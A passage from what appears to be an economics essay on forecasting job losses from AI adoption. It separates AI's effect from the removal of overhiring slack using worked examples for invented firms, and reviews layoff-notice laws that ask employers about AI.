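Each part affects a different share of the workforce, so its contribution to the average is smaller than its effect on a single firm.

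| Part | Effect at the firms concerned | Share of jobs | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | −0.5 | All | −0.5 |
| AI alone | −1 | Half | −0.5 |
| Slack alone | −1.5 | Half | −0.75 |
| Both together | −2 | A quarter | −0.5 |
| Total | | | −2.25 |

Each part then needs its own projection rule. Ordinary change can follow the industry's past trend. Slack is finite, so the combined part has to end when the slack runs out. The effect of AI alone depends on how much work firms hand over to it, and that amount could grow as adoption spreads and the systems improve.

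The table gives three five-year projections for the whole workforce, in percentage points a year. The first extends the average. The second assumes that all the slack is gone after two years, leaving only ordinary change and the effect of AI alone, which together come to −1 a year. The third also assumes that the effect of AI alone doubles each year, from −0.5 in the first year to −8 in the fifth.

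| Year | Average extended | Slack runs out after two years | Slack runs out and AI alone doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.25 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| 2 | −2.25 | −2.25 | −2.75 |
| 3 | −2.25 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 4 | −2.25 | −1 | −4.5 |
| 5 | −2.25 | −1 | −8.5 |
| Total | −11.25% | −7.5% | −20.5% |

Simple addition slightly overstates the losses, because each year's percentage applies to a smaller workforce. With compounding, −20.5% becomes about −19%.

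Slack can therefore bias a forecast in either direction. If AI's effect stays constant, extending the average makes the forecast too high, because more than half of the current losses come from slack and will stop. If AI's effect is growing, the forecast is far too low, because AI still causes only a small part of the current losses and the rest aren't growing. In the last column, total job losses hardly change in the first three years, because the slack runs out just as AI's effect takes off. An economist looking at the totals in year 3 would see a steady decline of about 2.5% a year and no sign that losses are about to accelerate.

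Doubling for five years is a severe assumption because it means that AI alone removes 31% of the original jobs at firms that use it, including 16% in the fifth year. If every firm without AI adopted it, that would account for only one doubling, so the rest would require AI to take over more work at each firm. A forecaster who assumes this should check that AI could do about a third of the needed work at these firms, and that they would cut jobs as a result.

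The example also simplifies how slack runs out. High-slack firms lose an extra 3.5 points a year with AI and 1.5 without it. If both groups started with 7% slack and all of the extra loss is slack removal, firms with AI run out after two years and firms without it after more than four and a half. Allowing for this would change the middle projection from −7.5% to about −8.5%.

### Where the method goes wrong

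Errors in measuring slack bias the estimate for AI. Suppose the measure puts a fifth of the firms in each group into the wrong slack category. Some firms classed as lean then have a lot of slack, and these lose many more jobs if they use AI. Measured job losses at "lean" firms are 0.8% without AI and 2.2% with it, so the estimate for AI alone is −1.4 points instead of −1. The combined part shrinks from −2 to −1.2 points.

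The projection makes this error larger because the forecaster counts some of a temporary loss as loss that will grow. Under the doubling rule, the five-year forecast changes from −20.5% to about −27%. The forecast could therefore be wrong by almost 7 points even if the average, the rules and the measure of AI use were all correct.

Another problem is that badly run firms may adopt AI late. Suppose high-slack firms account for a quarter of the jobs at firms with AI and three-quarters of the jobs at firms without it. Firms with AI then lose about 2.4% of their jobs a year, and firms without it lose about 1.6%. The simple comparison puts AI's effect at −0.75 points, which understates it because slack causes most of the cuts at the firms without AI. If the firms that overhired adopted first instead, and the proportions were reversed, the simple comparison would give −3.25 points. The direction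 of the bias therefore depends on which firms adopt early, and there is little evidence on this. Kharazian and colleagues found faster growth among adopters, which could reflect good management or overhiring.

Sorting firms into four groups removes this bias if every group has enough firms and the firms are otherwise comparable. But if badly run firms rarely adopt AI, the few that do are probably unusual. They may have a new chief executive who bought AI and cut staff in the same year, and the forecaster will then attribute the new executive's effect to the combination of AI and slack.

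The −2 points that arise only when AI and slack occur together also have no unique split. At high-slack firms with AI, the two causes together remove 4.5 points more than ordinary change does. A forecaster who counts AI first attributes −1 point to AI and −3.5 to slack, while one who counts slack first attributes −1.5 to slack and −3 to AI. AI's share of the total is therefore 22% or 67%, depending on the order. Splitting the −2 points equally gives AI 44%, but the equal split is only a convention. More data would measure the −2 points more precisely but wouldn't determine how to divide them between AI and slack.

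Job losses that involve both AI and slack removal end when the slack does, regardless of which cause they are assigned to. The assignment therefore matters less for the forecast than for an estimate of how many jobs AI has taken. The forecaster should report these losses separately and let readers assign them according to their question.

### What layoff notices could add

The federal WARN Act and similar state laws usually require large US employers to give notice of mass layoffs. Governments have started to use these notices to ask employers about AI.

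By May 2026, no employer had answered yes to New York's question about automation, the oldest such question. One reason may be that the state didn't change the law itself. Employers may therefore not know whether they have to answer, or whether automation counts only if it is the sole cause, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, said in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Even an honest yes could mean either that AI took over workers' tasks or that it prompted the employer to remove slack. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in their notices whether layoffs are related to AI or other technological change, according to National Law Review, and a yes there is ambiguous in the same way.

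California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires more. According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the law applies when AI or other automated technology that replaces or automates jobs causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must state how many of the layoffs are due to automation, in which occupations and places, which job functions the technology will automate, and the type of technology. The list of functions is the most useful part for a forecaster. If a company says that AI will take over invoice matching, researchers can compare its cuts with those at companies that do the same work without AI. Because the law excludes cuts that AI merely prompted, an employer that follows it closely should report only cuts caused by task displacement or made in anticipation of task displacement. The phrase "will be automated" doesn't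 separate these two, so researchers would need to check a year later whether the automation happened.

The law still covers only layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days at sites with 75 or more staff. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law left those thresholds and the penalties unchanged. An earlier draft, which the California Senate (2026) analyzed in April, would also have required notice when an employer stopped hiring for a job because of AI, but the final law only asks for a state report on hiring by 2028. That is a serious gap because the shortfall in young workers' jobs comes mainly from reduced hiring.

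Proposed laws would require reporting on hiring as well as layoffs. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bill by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would make listed companies, federal agencies and some private firms report each quarter how many layoffs, new hires, unfilled positions and workers in retraining are "substantially due" to AI. House members introduced a version in June 2026. New York's legislature has passed an AI Labor Information Act that would require listed companies and firms with more than 50 staff to report similar numbers each year, including reductions in employees' hours. In late August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

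All these rules ask employers to judge the cause, and employers often can't. The insurer that cut ten unneeded people along with eight whose work software took over might report 8 or 18. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six federal bills, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Cost also affects what employers report. Another New York bill, described in National Law Review, would entitle workers displaced by technology to a 90-day transition with continued pay or retraining. A company could avoid that expense by attributing the layoffs to restructuring, so the reported number of layoffs due to technology would probably be too low.

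Asking employers for facts would help more than asking for their reasons for cutting jobs. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), a group of senators asked in March 2026 for the federal survey of hiring and layoffs to record the occupations and wages of workers who are hired and of those who leave. Employers could report these without judging the role of AI. A forecaster could learn even more if employers also reported their headcount by occupation in 2019 and 2022, to measure slack, and the date AI began to handle each function, to measure its use. Companies already have most of this information. They might object to revealing it, but a statistical agency could publish only totals.

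### State the forecast as a range

Forecasters don't know how long slack will last or how fast AI's effect will grow, so they should try a range of values for both. The table does this for the invented firms over five years.

| | AI alone stays constant | AI alone grows by 50% a year | AI alone doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack lasts two years | −7.5% | −11.6% | −20.5% |
| Slack lasts all five years | −11.25% | −15.3% | −24.25% |

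Extending the average gives a total of −11.25% by year 5, and assuming that slack vanishes while the AI effect grows by half each year gives nearly the same total. A forecaster who got that total right could still be badly wrong about year 6, when the loss would be 2.25% under the first assumption and 4.3% under the second.

Over five years, the result varies by 13 points depending on how fast AI's effect grows, but by less than 4 depending on how long the slack lasts. Over two years, slack matters more. If AI's effect is constant, slack and its combination with AI account for 2.5 of the 4.5 points lost, while doubling AI's effect in the second year adds only half a point. It is therefore more useful to measure slack when forecasting next year's layoffs and to study how firms use AI when forecasting 2031.

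A forecast should state the assumptions behind its range and give two totals for AI, one for cuts due to AI alone and one for all cuts that needed AI, including the combined part. If slack lasts two years and AI's effect is constant, these totals are 2.5% and 3.5% of jobs over five years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly report estimates with and without an adjustment for education, which they say bracket a range.

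The middle of a range this wide is only as reliable as the probabilities assigned to the scenarios within it. A forecaster who thinks AI's effect is as likely to double each year as to stay constant should say so, because that judgment affects the forecast more than anything in the payroll data.

Two of the four groups can narrow the range as years pass. High-slack firms without AI show how fast slack is running out. When their losses fall from 2% to the 0.5% that lean firms without AI lose, little slack is left to remove, at least without AI to prompt it. Lean firms with AI show how fast AI's own effect is growing, because they have little slack to remove. If their losses went from 1.5% to 2.5% and then 4.5%, the part above the 0.5% baseline would have doubled each time, in line with the doubling assumption, even if total job losses had barely changed.
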